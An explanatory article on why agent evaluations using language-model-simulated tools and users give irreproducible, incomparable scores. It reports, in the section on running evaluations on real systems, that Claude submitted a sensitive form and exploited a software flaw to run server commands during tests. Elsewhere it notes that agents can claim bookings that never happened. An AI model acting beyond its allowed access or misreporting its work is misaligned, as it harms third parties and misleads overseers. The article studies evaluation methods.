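# Reproducible evaluation environments for language models, and why under-specified simulations give incomparable runs

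## The parts of an evaluation and what makes two runs comparable

An evaluation of a language-model agent is a test in which a model receives a goal and a set of tools, works on an application until it stops, and is then scored. Older tests of language models scored the answer to a question, whereas an agent takes many steps. For example, it looks up a record, changes something, reads the result and decides what to do next. An early mistake or an oddity in the application can spoil every step that follows.

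Suppose an online shop wants to know whether a model can staff its refund desk. The *agent* is the model together with the software that lets it call tools. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also treats the two as one thing under test. This agent has three tools: `get_order` fetches the record of an order, `issue_refund` pays money back, and `send_email` writes to the customer. The *environment* is everything the agent interacts with: the shop's application, its data and, if the test includes a conversation, the customer. A second language model often plays the customer and is then called a *simulated user*. The application's *state* is all the facts in it at one moment, such as records, balances and the clock.

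A *run* (Anthropic calls it a "trial") is one attempt at one task, from the starting state to the stop. The *objective* is the goal plus the test for whether the agent met it. A *grader*, which can be a program, a model or a person, applies that test to the finished run. Anthropic points out that an agent can say it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation, which is a good reason to check the final state as well as the agent's words. The *log* records the run's messages, calls, responses, state changes and settings in order.

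The agent's task is to refund order 1042, which cost 80 dollars and reached the customer on 1 March. The desk's *specification* is the written description that fixes its starting state, rules and outputs. This one omits today's date, the length of the refund window, whether the desk allows partial refunds, and whether the shop automatically emails the customer when a refund goes through. If the shop does send that email, an agent that also calls `send_email` will have emailed the customer twice.

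### What an environment does with a call

Stripped down, an environment does one thing over and over. It takes the current state and a call, and returns a new state and a response:

(s′, o) = f(s, a)

Here a is the call, s is the state before it, s′ is the state after it, and o is the response. The function f is the *transition rule*. At the refund desk, s might hold order 1042 with nothing refunded, and a might be `issue_refund(1042, 80)`. Then s′ holds the same order with 80 dollars refunded, and o is a confirmation message. The agent receives o but never sees s′ directly. Two environments can therefore return the same confirmation but store different records, and the agent cannot detect the difference until a later call exposes it.

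Programmers can write f as ordinary code. Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, a benchmark of how well language models imitate applications, add one more input to the formula, for things the code reads while it runs, such as the clock. Once those are fixed, the same state and the same call give one answer, every time. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) relied on exactly this property. It describes ten tools for contacts, calendar, email, weather and the like, all of which return identical outputs for identical inputs, so whatever differed between runs had to come from the agent. (The paper calls these tools "simulated", but they are code.)

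The alternative is a *simulator*, a language model that reads the agent's call and writes the response itself. *OCCUBENCH* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated workplaces, gives its simulator a configuration with four parts: a prompt with the workplace's rules, a list of tools with their parameters, a starting state, and notes on what each field of the state means (for instance, that a hotel's remaining rooms go down after each booking). The simulator then has to infer the current state from the conversation in its context window (the text it can read), because no database stores it.

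Hu and colleagues write this as a function with an equals sign. But a language model ordinarily draws its text from a probability distribution, so a more honest way to put it is

(s′, o) ~ P(· | h, a, c)

where h is the history of calls and responses, c is the configuration, and the tilde means "is a draw from". The same call after the same history can bring back different answers.

The refund desk's specification leaves out the current date and the length of the refund window. If the desk were written in code, a programmer would have to supply both before the program could compare the days since delivery with the window. A simulator can run without them. In one run it accepts the refund, and in another it replies that the 30-day window closed on 31 March. Both replies fit the specification, which makes the environment *under-specified*. The simulator's instructions can even push it to invent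 missing details such as the date. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026), a paper on training agents, reprints a prompt that tells its simulator to check that the call is well formed and that the tool exists, then produce output that mirrors "real tool behavior with concrete, specific data".

Call each complete way of filling the gaps a *world*. If each of the four gaps had only two possible fillings there would already be sixteen worlds, and dates and windows can take many more values than two. An agent's chance of passing is then an average over worlds:

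P(pass) = Σ P(w) × P(pass | w)

with the sum running over every world w. Take an agent that issues the refund whenever the desk lets it, and a grader that looks for 80 dollars refunded in the records. That agent's score is simply the share of runs in which the simulator happened to leave the window open. It could be 70% with one simulator and 50% with another (invented figures), and the agent would not have changed at all.

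### Why a language model plays the application

Evaluators often can't use code, despite its advantages, because they have no application to test on. Hu and colleagues cite emergency triage, nuclear safety alerts and customs declarations, where the working systems are internal to organisations, have no public interface and have irreversible consequences. Building a substitute also takes a lot of work. Adding a domain to WebArena, a test bed of cloned websites, requires deploying and configuring whole web applications. With a simulator, evaluators only have to write a configuration, which is how Hu and colleagues covered 100 job scenarios.

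Running evaluations on real systems can also be unsafe. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website and exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the sites in the report belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, but it has cut live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). Outside services can also change or go down. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026), which covers the infrastructure for training models by trial and error, lists controlled environments and replayed interactions among the ways to depend less on them.

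Safety and stability are reasons to use any kind of stand-in, and a coded one provides them as well as a language model does. The reason to use a language model in particular is that the systems an evaluation needs may be missing and costly to build.

### How the problem came into view

ToolEmu, a 2023 project by Yangjun Ruan and colleagues, popularized simulated tools. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, report that GPT-4 simulated 311 tools across 144 test cases, and that a case took about 15 minutes, compared with about 8 hours in a real sandbox. Human reviewers judged 68.8% of the failures that ToolEmu flagged to be real-world risks. The survey calls the other 31.2% a false positive rate, but it is the share of flagged failures that the reviewers did not confirm. Safety testers seem to have mostly chosen sandboxes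 instead, since the survey classifies 34 of 40 agent-safety benchmarks as sandboxes with real or structured tools and one as simulated.

The wider complaint that agent evaluations could not be reproduced got its best-known statement a year later, from Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*. The agents in that paper are long obsolete. Its five causes of trouble have aged better:

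- The scripts that came with benchmarks assumed things about agents that did not hold for all of them, so developers wrote their own.
- Developers reused tests made for plain language models and patched them differently. HumanEval, a programming test, lacked example test cases for 3 of its 164 problems; some teams dropped the three and another wrote the missing examples.
- Runs were expensive. One pass over SWE-bench, a large set of software repairs, could cost more than 8,000 dollars, so few papers gave error bars.
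- Environments interfered. WebArena's copy of Reddit limits how often a user may post, so posting tasks failed more when they ran one after another.
- Bugs crept in, and two agents' evaluations marked some wrong results as correct.

Only the Reddit case concerns the environment in the narrow sense. No language model simulated the application in that case, and state left over from earlier tasks was enough to make runs incomparable.

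Standards bodies have since slowly taken up the subject. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments that NIST, the US standards agency, kept open until March 2026, says that consistent practices for reproducible evaluation "are only beginning to emerge". In July, NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, published a best-practice document that does not cover agent evaluations. It says that many of its practices carry over to agents, but that agents raise extra problems, including sandbox configuration.

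### Three things "reproducible" can mean

Kapoor and colleagues use the common definition of reproducibility, that a paper's code and data should be enough to reproduce its results. For an agent in an environment, this definition doesn't specify what must come out the same. People use "reproducibility" to mean at least three different things, and an evaluation can provide one without the others.

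**Repeating a run exactly** means getting the same responses and the same changes of state at every step. Explaining a particular failure requires this, because the explanation usually takes the form "had the desk answered differently here, the agent would have done that". Exact repetition is hard even when the environment is written in code. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) took 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a coded environment, and executed the agents' recorded code again without a language model. Restoring the declared settings reproduced 42 of the runs, and also resetting the random-number generator before every interaction raised that to 68. Most of this gap of 26 runs came from differences in printed output, which shows that a run can fail to repeat exactly and still get the same verdict. When only database changes and verdicts were compared, the gap was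 four runs, with one more case unknown.

**Getting the same score again, within a stated error,** is a looser demand, because individual runs may differ as long as the average holds. A claim such as "this agent completes 62% of refund tasks, give or take 4 points" needs this kind of reproducibility. In 2024 the field was far from achieving it. Kapoor and colleagues ran published agents five times each and found that many reported accuracies were higher than the best of their five runs. NIST has since proposed statistical models for estimating the uncertainty of benchmark scores more precisely. It illustrated them on 22 language models, but only with question-and-answer tests, which have no environment that can vary. An error bar covers only what varied across the runs. Five hundred runs at the refund desk with one simulator will give a narrow interval, but that interval doesn't account for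 a change of simulator.

Two runs are *comparable* if a difference in score can be attributed to the agents. This requires both agents to have the same grader, the same limits on steps and time, and the same P(w) in the formula above, or better still the same individual worlds. Two companies could each test an agent at their own simulated refund desk, get scores that are stable to within a point, and still not learn which agent is better. Even when two agents share a simulator, their actions can lead to different worlds. If one agent begins with `get_order`, the response may include a date, which the simulator must then keep for the rest of the run. If the other goes straight to `issue_refund`, the date remains unspecified.

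What an evaluation needs therefore depends on what its authors want to claim. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, separate three purposes that people tend to run together: checking that a new version has not got worse, ranking systems against each other, and measuring what a system can do. They also count the environment's starting state as part of the test's input, which makes an unrecorded starting state as serious as an unrecorded question. Their purposes, plus the explanation of single failures, line up with the demands roughly like this:

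| Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|
| "The agent refused the refund because `get_order` returned a wrong date" | Exact repetition of that run, up to the point where the investigator changes the date |
| "The new version is no worse than the old one" | A fair comparison of the two versions, with an error small enough to show a drop that matters |
| "Agent A is better than agent B at refunds" | A fair comparison, with an error smaller than the gap between them |
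| "The agent completes 62% of refund tasks" | The same score again within the stated error, and a refund desk that resembles real ones |

The resemblance in the last row is separate from reproducibility. A coded refund desk with a two-day window would return the same score for years, but that score would be of little use to a shop with a 30-day window.

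## Why a language model answers differently when details are missing

An agent at the refund desk calls `issue_refund(1042, 80)`. The specification gives no date or refund window, so it doesn't determine whether the desk should pay, but the simulator still has to respond. Like any language model, the simulator computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Responses beginning "Refund issued" might have a probability of two-thirds, and those beginning "Refund declined" one-third. These figures are invented, but a split like this is likely wherever the text so far leaves a question open.

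In one run the simulator samples "issued", and in another it samples "declined". It completes each response with matching details, such as a processing date or a reason for the refusal. Each response then enters the simulator's context window and affects everything the simulator generates afterward. If the agent then calls `get_order`, it will probably see an 80 dollar refund in the "issued" run, and a delivered order past its return date in the "declined" run.

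The two runs are unlikely to converge. A language model gives high probability to text that fits the preceding text, so one early draw determines many later ones. The agent also behaves differently after a refusal. It may try a partial refund of 40 dollars, and the simulator's output must then establish whether the desk allows partial refunds, which never comes up in the run where the refund went through.

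### The missing fact does not exist until the simulator writes it

When a prompt doesn't specify the date, the simulator makes one up when asked rather than revealing one it had already chosen. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) illustrates this with the game of 20 Questions. A person hosting the game picks an object and answers questions about it, whereas a language model answers without having picked one. If the player gives up, the model names an object that fits its earlier answers, and if the player regenerates that reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well.

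*Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) examines where a chat system could store an unspoken choice. The model's weights are the same for all users and do not change during a conversation. The server keeps intermediate results between turns to save time, but it computes them from the text, so they contain no trace of a decision the model never wrote down. Hidden reasoning could hold the choice, and some newer interfaces keep that reasoning between turns, but this only helps if the model wrote the choice there.

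*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) also gives a proof. Suppose two secrets both fit the conversation so far, and a question has a different right answer for each. A model that sees only the conversation has the same probabilities for its reply whichever secret is supposed to be the true one, so it can't reliably answer correctly for both. In the refund desk example, the two secrets are a 14-day window and a 30-day window, and neither applies until a response states which one does.

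Baldelli and colleagues then tested this. A model hosted Hangman, or played a patient with a hidden illness, for four turns. They copied the conversation into several branches, asked for the secret in one, and asked in the others about particular candidates that were still possible. A model passed if it confirmed the secret it had revealed and no other. Four open-weight models passed between 2% and 26% of the time. A private notepad, which the program showed to the model again at every turn, raised this to as much as 100% in Hangman, but one of the four never got above 20% as the patient. In a separate check of commercial products, Gemini 3's reasoning summary showed it choosing GALAXY as the secret word. One turn later it told the player that the word had no "A", because it was now reasoning from JUNGLE.

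Settling facts late does not necessarily affect a simulator's average score. Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated hosts of Bulls and Cows, a game in which a player guesses a hidden five-digit number. One host fixed the number at the start. The other picked a random number for each guess, from the numbers still consistent with its earlier answers, and answered as if that were the hidden number. Players needed 5.92 guesses on average against either host, and the two kinds of game are statistically identical. A simulator that worked like the second host would give the same average score as one that drew the date and the window before the run began.

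Real simulators can depart from this ideal in ways that are hard to detect. Kocakir and Ugurdag also tried a host that always gave whichever answer left the most numbers possible. This host never contradicted itself either, but its games lasted 41% longer. A simulated refund desk could similarly settle every open question against the agent, and an evaluator who checked its responses for contradictions would find none.

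Language models can also contradict themselves outright. ChatGPT Voice did so in all five games of Bulls and Cows that the two researchers played with it in November 2026, each time by the seventh turn. This is a small sample from one voice product, and scoring digits against every earlier guess is much harder than repeating a date already in the text. But small error rates add up over a run. In the simulations, a host that stayed consistent with its own history on 95% of turns still contradicted itself in 12% of games.

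### How often two runs agree

If a missing detail can take several values with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, two independent runs both land on value i with probability pᵢ². The chance that they agree on the detail is the sum:

P(agree) = Σ pᵢ²

If a model fills in a missing detail one way two-thirds of the time and another way one-third of the time, the chance that two runs agree on it is 4/9 + 1/9 = 5/9, or about 56%. For five such details, independent of one another, the chance that two runs agree on all of them is (5/9)⁵, or about 5%. So roughly 19 out of 20 pairs of runs differ in at least one detail, even though each detail has a clear favourite. Even if each of the five details splits nine to one, two runs agree on all of them only 37% of the time. A missing date can be far worse, since two runs of a simulator that chooses evenly among 30 days would get the same date only one time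 in 30.

Two runs can disagree only on details that come up in both. If no response in a run mentions the rule on partial refunds and no record depends on it, the rule has no value in that run. Two runs that involve the same two of the five details agree on both 31% of the time, compared with 5% for runs that involve all five.

The number of missing details the simulator has to fill in depends partly on the agent. If the agent immediately tries to issue a full refund, the simulator has to fill in today's date and the refund window. If the agent first tries a partial refund and then emails the customer, the simulator also has to fill in the partial-refund rule and the automatic email. The more thorough agent therefore faces a more variable environment, which alone will probably make its score noisier. The simulator can also fill in missing details unprompted, for instance by printing today's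 date in an order record.

Different facts do not always lead to different scores. With a 30-day window, for example, it makes no difference whether today is 10 March or 12 March. But if the verdict depends on a single detail that comes out one way two-thirds of the time and the other way one-third of the time, two runs of the same agent will give one pass and one failure in 4/9 of cases, or about 44%.

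### Sampling and temperature

Two runs with the same simulator can part for four reasons. The simulator draws its text at random, the arithmetic on the server varies, the provider changes the model, or the agents take different routes to the same question. An evaluator can turn the random draw down, and on many models off, with a setting called *temperature*. If the model gives token i a score yᵢ, then at temperature T

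P(token i) = e^(yᵢ/T) / Σ e^(yⱼ/T)

where the sum runs over all tokens j. Halving the temperature squares the ratio between any two probabilities. A two-to-one preference for "issued" at T = 1 becomes four to one at T = 0.5, and the chance of agreeing on five such details goes from 5% to about 15%. As T approaches zero the top token wins every time.

At temperature zero, the simulator still has to fill in the missing information. The desk now always pays because this simulator is more likely to choose paying, and one with the opposite tendency would always refuse. The evaluator has fixed one version of the environment without choosing it, and perhaps without knowing which.

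Some models do not let users set a temperature. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) points out that GPT-5 is one of them, and describes sending it the same 43 software requirements three times. The overall success rate stayed close to 96%, but only 33 of the 43 requirements had the same number of valid test cases all three times. Individual results can therefore vary even when the average is stable, which is a problem for someone who needs to repeat a particular run.

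### Temperature zero on a shared server

Hosted models can vary between runs even at temperature zero. Atıl, Aykent and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, ran five models on eight tasks ten times each, with every setting chosen to remove randomness. Accuracy on the same task differed by up to 15% between runs. Their abstract also reports a gap of up to 70%, but this is between two hypothetical scores rather than two actual runs. One score counts a question as correct if any of the ten runs got it right, and the other counts it only if all ten did.

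*Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024, preprint) reports tests of older models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, two Llama 3 models and Mixtral. When GPT-4o answered college mathematics questions with a few worked examples in the prompt, it gave the same answer in all ten runs for half of the questions, but its full text was not identical across the ten runs for any question. Longer outputs were less stable, which is a problem for simulators because a realistic order record can have dozens of fields. When the researchers ran the smaller Llama model on their own machines without any speed optimizations, its output was the same every time, which suggests that the variation comes from how providers serve models rather than from the models themselves.

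*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI lab Thinking Machines, explains how a server's load can change a model's answer to the same request. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because the 0.1 is lost when added to such a large number, whereas 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch. The fastest way to split up the additions depends on the batch size, which depends on how many other people are using the server. The same request can therefore get slightly different token scores at busy and quiet times. Usually the difference doesn't affect which token scores highest, but it can when the top two are nearly tied.

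Thinking Machines asked an open-weight Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

That fork was harmless because both names are correct. In an under-specified refund-desk simulation, a fork may determine whether the refund is issued or declined. Gaps in a specification plausibly make such forks more common, though no experiment here tests this directly. If the specification states a 30-day window and today's date, the right response should be so much more probable than the others that a rounding difference can't change which one the model chooses. If both are missing, the leading responses may be close in probability, and then rounding can decide between them. *LLMs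 Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) attributes the high unreliability it found at temperature zero to small differences that compound over tokens and turns. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes the same effect in reasoning models, where a rounding difference in the first few tokens can change the rest of the chain of thought.

The remedy is to make the order of additions independent of the batch, so that a request gets the same result whichever other requests are processed with it. With software changed in this way, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines' Feynman texts came out identical. The change also made the software slower. Even with some tuning, a separate test job took 42 seconds instead of 26.

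vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving models, now have modes of this kind. *Vosti* (2026) defines deterministic inference more strictly, as bit-for-bit identical token scores however the server schedules the work. It found mismatches in both programs' modes when it varied other conditions, such as how the server splits a long prompt. Batch-independent computation can also be slow. *CoRun* (2026) measured matrix multiplications up to 36 times slower in this form, and avoids most of the slowdown by padding batches to a constant shape. In November, *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reduced the slowdown of the whole server to between 4% and 17%, whereas existing deterministic modes take 1.67 to 10.3 times as long as normal.

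An evaluator who runs an open-weight simulator on their own machines can remove most of this variation fairly easily, provided that the machines and software stay the same. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) tested one 7-billion-parameter model on the same school mathematics test under four serving programs. The scores ranged from 74.1% to 78.6%, even though most of the programs showed no variation from run to run. An evaluator who rents a closed model through an API can't choose the machines or the software.

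### Changes that nobody announces

A provider can also replace or alter the model it serves under a given name. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists ways this can happen, including further training, compression to a lower numerical precision, a new system prompt, different graphics chips or drivers, and routing errors that send requests to a misconfigured server.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives an idea of how often this happens. The researchers queried 189 hosted endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months and tracked the probabilities returned with a single token. They found 37 suspected changes, detected statistically but not confirmed, across 29 endpoints, or about 15% of those tracked. All but three of the suspected changes affected open-weight models, where users might have expected the provider to serve the published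 files. When the researchers asked some of the providers, two replied that they could not share details, and one of them added that it makes changes regularly.

An unannounced change to the simulator is a greater threat to a comparison than sampling noise, because extra runs do not average it out. If a team tests its old agent in May and its new one in August, the difference in score may come from a change in the simulator. Alternating runs of the two agents within the same hours removes most of this risk.

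### The order of the questions

A simulator that runs at temperature zero on a frozen model, with arithmetic that never varies, always gives the same response to the same text. Two agents can still get different facts from it, because they send it different text.

Give the refund desk one more tool, `get_policy`, which returns the refund rules, and let its `get_order` response include today's date. Agent A calls `get_order` and then `get_policy`. Agent B calls `get_policy` and then `get_order`. Both then ask for the refund. The specification still leaves out the date and the window, and the simulator's probabilities for each combination are as follows (invented again):

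| Today's date | 14-day window | 30-day window | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 20 April | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Total | 0.35 | 0.65 | 1.00 |

With Agent A, the simulator has to choose the date before the refund window. It picks the likelier date, 10 March, and then the likelier window given that date, 14 days. The order arrived nine days earlier, on 1 March, so the desk grants the refund. With Agent B, the simulator has to choose the window first. It picks 30 days, and then the likelier date given that window, 20 April. Fifty days have passed, so the desk refuses the refund. Agent A passes every time and Agent B fails every time, even though they ask the same two questions and are equally good at the job. Repeating the test a thousand times would only make the false result look more certain.

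Sampling would have been fairer here. The probability of a pair of facts is the same whichever one the simulator draws first, so both agents would have found the window open in 55% of runs. Temperature zero replaced sampling noise, which averages out over many runs, with a persistent bias. This example is also a favorable case, since it assumes that the simulator's responses come from one consistent table whatever the order of the questions, and a language model need not have one.

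*Demystifying the oracle* (2026) describes a web version of 20 Questions for teaching students how language models work, and shows that different histories of questions lead to different secret objects. It compares this to a variant described by the physicist John Archibald Wheeler, in which there is no object at the start and the questions produce one.

An agent's other actions, as well as its questions, can affect the rules a simulator applies. Suppose an agent emails the customer before requesting the refund and writes, as a guess, that the order is "within our 30-day window". The email is now in the simulator's context, and the simulator may well adopt the guess as the shop's policy. In a coded desk, the email would go into an outbox and the window would stay as the programmer set it. Coded applications also depend on what has happened before (a second refund of the same order should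 fail), but only through the state, and reading a record or sending an email cannot change a rule.

The fixes for the other three causes do not remove this one. Removing it requires settling the facts before the run starts and including them in the simulator's input at every step.

### Errors under a complete specification

Specifying the facts stops a simulator from varying them between runs, but its answers can still be wrong. For example, a simulated refund desk with a stated 30-day window might refuse every refund on day 20, which is repeatable but incorrect. If no window is stated, the desk can pay in half of its runs without breaking any rule, but those runs are useless for comparison.

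EnvSimBench, a benchmark by Liu and colleagues, measures how often language models err when predicting the results of tool calls. A GPT-4o-mini agent worked through coded environments while a program recorded each call's response and the state before and after it. The benchmark uses 400 of these calls, from 167 environments. Each model under test received the state before the call, the call itself and the tool's code, and had to predict the response and every change to the state. A prediction counted as correct only if it exactly matched the program's output. The seven models tested were DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6, MiniMax-M2.7 and GLM-5, all answering without a reasoning mode.

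When a call changed nothing, the models predicted the state correctly at least 99% of the time. When it changed something, they managed between 10% (DeepSeek) and 23% (Qwen). Most of the drop comes within the first few changes. Liu and colleagues later built a larger set with 100 calls at each number of changes, and it shows the same pattern:

| Changes made by the call | State correct, original 400 calls | State correct, larger set |
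|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99–100% | 98–100% |
| 1 | 36–72% | 53–81% |
| 2 | 8–28% | 22–39% |
| 5 | 0–4% | 1–6% |

The decline is somewhat uneven, and some models recover to 24% at seven changes in the larger set. In the original benchmark, a similar recovery came from calls that repeat one simple change many times, such as blocking a week of dates in a calendar. The larger set helps because some groups in the original are very small. Only 20 of the 400 calls are failed calls, and at some of the highest numbers of changes, a single call moves the score by 17 to 25 points.

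Even with reasoning turned on, the seven models scored only 19% to 25% on calls that changed the state. Reasoning nearly doubled DeepSeek's score, from 10% to 19%, but changed the other six scores by less than three points. All seven models were available when the benchmark came out in May 2026, and newer models may do better.

The agent cannot see many of the errors. Liu and colleagues examined calls that required three or more changes and for which the predicted state was wrong. For four of the models (DeepSeek, GLM, GPT and Gemini), the response text was still exactly right in 50% to 64% of these cases. When broken down by number of changes, the shares were mostly higher, between 63% and 90% for these models at three, four and five changes. At the refund desk, the agent would see a message confirming an 80-dollar refund while the record still showed nothing refunded. The agent would have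 no reason to try again, and a grader that reads the record would fail it.

Some of the errors the benchmark counts are due to missing information. Between 23% and 28% of the failures with three or more changes involve a value that exists only when the program runs, such as the current time. In one case, a call to check a one-time password had to update five fields. Qwen found all five but wrote a time that was 34 seconds off, and the benchmark marked the whole prediction wrong. The specification included the full state and the source code but not the time, so no model could have known it.

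Simulators can also fail, and disagree with one another, when the specification is complete. One call submitted three valid wildlife sightings. DeepSeek rejected them as duplicates made within a minute of each other, though they were more than 11 days apart. Gemini, GPT and GLM rejected them for supposedly invalid latitudes, including 38.75 degrees, which is roughly Lisbon's. Claude and MiniMax accepted the sightings but recorded wrong values. In another case, a valid call marked a task as completed when the supplied state listed it as in progress. DeepSeek replied that the task was already complete, Gemini that a dependency was unmet, and MiniMax that the task did not exist. Liu and colleagues think the models' general knowledge of such applications overrides the facts they are given.

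These scores don't predict how a whole evaluation would go. Exact matching marks a response wrong for a single incorrect timestamp, which may never affect a verdict. On the other hand, each prediction started from a correct state, whereas a simulator in a long run usually has to work out the state from the conversation and can build on its own mistakes. The benchmark also doesn't measure how much a model's responses vary when it gets the same call again. Liu and colleagues calculated their error bars by resampling the test calls, not by repeating them, so it is unknown whether DeepSeek would reject the three sightings a second time, or for the same reason.

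## How far scores move when the simulator or simulated user is changed

Simulators fill the gaps in a specification differently, so replacing the simulator should change an agent's score. To measure how much, Hu and colleagues gave eight agents the 382 tasks in their set of simulated workplaces under each of three simulators: Gemini 3 Flash (the benchmark's default), Qwen 3.5 Plus and GPT-5.2. An automated verifier checked each run against a rubric, and the score is the percentage of tasks completed.

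| Agent | Gemini 3 Flash as simulator | Qwen 3.5 Plus as simulator | GPT-5.2 as simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 79.6 | 74.3 | 42.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3 | 68.6 | 28.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 66.2 | 33.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 69.9 | 61.8 | 28.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 69.6 | 65.2 | 29.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64.1 | 52.4 | 23.0 |
| GLM-5 | 62.6 | 64.1 | 23.6 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 53.9 | 54.7 | 25.4 |
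| Average | 67.9 | 63.4 | 29.3 |

Switching the simulator from Gemini Flash to Qwen lowered the average score by only 4.5 points, but Kimi lost 11.7 points while GLM-5 and MiniMax gained slightly. With GPT-5.2 as the simulator, the average fell by more than half. GPT-5.2 was also the best agent with every simulator, so a model that does these jobs well can still be poor at simulating the workplace.

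### Three failed runs

Hu and colleagues illustrate the low scores with three tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 passed when Gemini Flash was the simulator and failed when GPT-5.2 was. They blame the simulator for all three failures more confidently than their transcripts justify.

In the first task, set in an emergency department, the agent has to discharge a patient from Exam Room 2 and move a feverish patient into the vacated room. Gemini Flash listed two exam rooms, both occupied. GPT-5.2 added Rooms 3 and 4, both empty, and the agent put the feverish patient in Room 3. The run failed because the rubric required Room 2. GPT-5.2 had invented the extra rooms, but the agent also made a mistake, because the instruction told it to use the vacated room. It could not have made that mistake in Gemini Flash's version, where no other room was empty.

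In the second, the agent has to hand an urgent database ticket to an available specialist in a North American time zone. In the calls that Hu and colleagues print, the agent asked for staff of tier 2 and above under Gemini Flash, but tier 3 and above under GPT-5.2. The Gemini Flash roster showed Raj, a tier 2 database specialist, and a tier 3 manager. The GPT-5.2 roster showed only the manager, who got the ticket, and the run failed. Hu and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 dropped Raj, whom the starting state lists. But if the printed calls are accurate, a correct roster would have left Raj out, and the failure was the agent's.

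The third case is very similar to the refund desk. A customer wants to return a product with a damaged lithium battery. In both simulations, the product arrived on 10 November 2023 and the return window was 30 days. Gemini Flash authorized the return, while GPT-5.2 used 2026 as the current year and refused it because the window had expired. The order record included the window, but today's date was missing. Hu and colleagues call the refusal an invented rule because the task never asked for a date check, but a coded shop that enforced its window and read the computer's clock would also have refused. The agent requested a refund of 899.99 dollars under Gemini Flash and 499.99 dollars under GPT-5.2, so the simulators had probably also made up different prices.

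The hospital rooms are the only detail in the three examples that the simulator clearly invented. Stating a date would probably have prevented the failed return, whichever model played the shop. Hu and colleagues do not count how often each kind of failure occurred, so we can't use these three examples to explain the drop of almost 39 points.

The drop also overstates how much worse GPT-5.2 is as a simulator, because of how the tasks were chosen. Hu and colleagues ran every candidate task several times with Gemini Flash as the simulator and threw out those that no run passed. This removed the tasks that Gemini Flash made impossible, but not those that only GPT-5.2 makes impossible. The battery return may be one of these, since no agent can get it authorized if the simulator treats the year as 2026. Screening the tasks under GPT-5.2 would probably have favoured GPT-5.2 in the same way, though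 nobody has tried it. Hu and colleagues advise evaluators who change simulators to check the new one's quality or recheck that the tasks can be solved.

### What agreement between rankings can show

The paper's main conclusion is that a capable enough simulator gives reliable rankings. Eight agents form 28 pairs, and in 24 of them the same agent scored higher under both Gemini Flash and Qwen.

The simulator they reject does almost as well on this count. From the scores in the table, Gemini Flash and GPT-5.2 agree on 21 of the 28 pairs, with six reversals and one tie. Qwen and GPT-5.2 agree on 23, only one fewer than the two simulators that supposedly demonstrate reliability. (Two random orderings would agree on 14 on average.)

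A simulator can be badly flawed and still preserve the ranking perfectly if its flaws lower every agent's score by the same proportion. Suppose it made a random 57% of tasks impossible for every agent. Each agent would keep about 43% of its score and the average would fall from 67.9 to about 29, but all 28 pairs of agents would stay in the same order.

Agreement can also be high because some agents' scores are far apart. GPT-5.2 leads in every column, so all columns agree on the seven of the 28 pairs that include it. The Gemini Flash and GPT-5.2 columns agree on 14 of the other 21 pairs, where chance would give 10 or 11 on average.

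In Hu and colleagues' comparison, four pairs of agents swap places when the simulator changes from Gemini Flash to Qwen. Kimi beats MiniMax by 10.2 points under Gemini Flash but loses by 2.3 under Qwen, and it leads GLM-5 by 1.5 points under Gemini Flash but trails by 11.7 under Qwen. Hu and colleagues play down the reversals as cases of mid-ranked agents with small gaps, which is true of the pair Qwen and DeepSeek but not of these two. Some of the movement may be chance, since a score based on 382 tasks has a standard error of up to about 2.5 points. The comparison does not include a second run with the same simulator, which would show how many pairs swap places by chance alone.

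High overall agreement between two rankings can hide frequent errors on close pairs. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) ranked 25 customer-service agent set-ups by a language-model judge's scores and again by a largely automatic check of what the agent had done. The rank correlation was 0.94, where 1 means an identical order, and 0.93 when a different model simulated the customer. Yet when two agents' success rates were within 10 points of each other, the judge scored the worse one higher 31% of the time, compared with less than 1% for pairs further apart. The study tested a judge rather than a simulated application, but the same problem applies to both. A team choosing between two good agents needs the close pairs to be right, and the correlation depends mostly on the easy ones.

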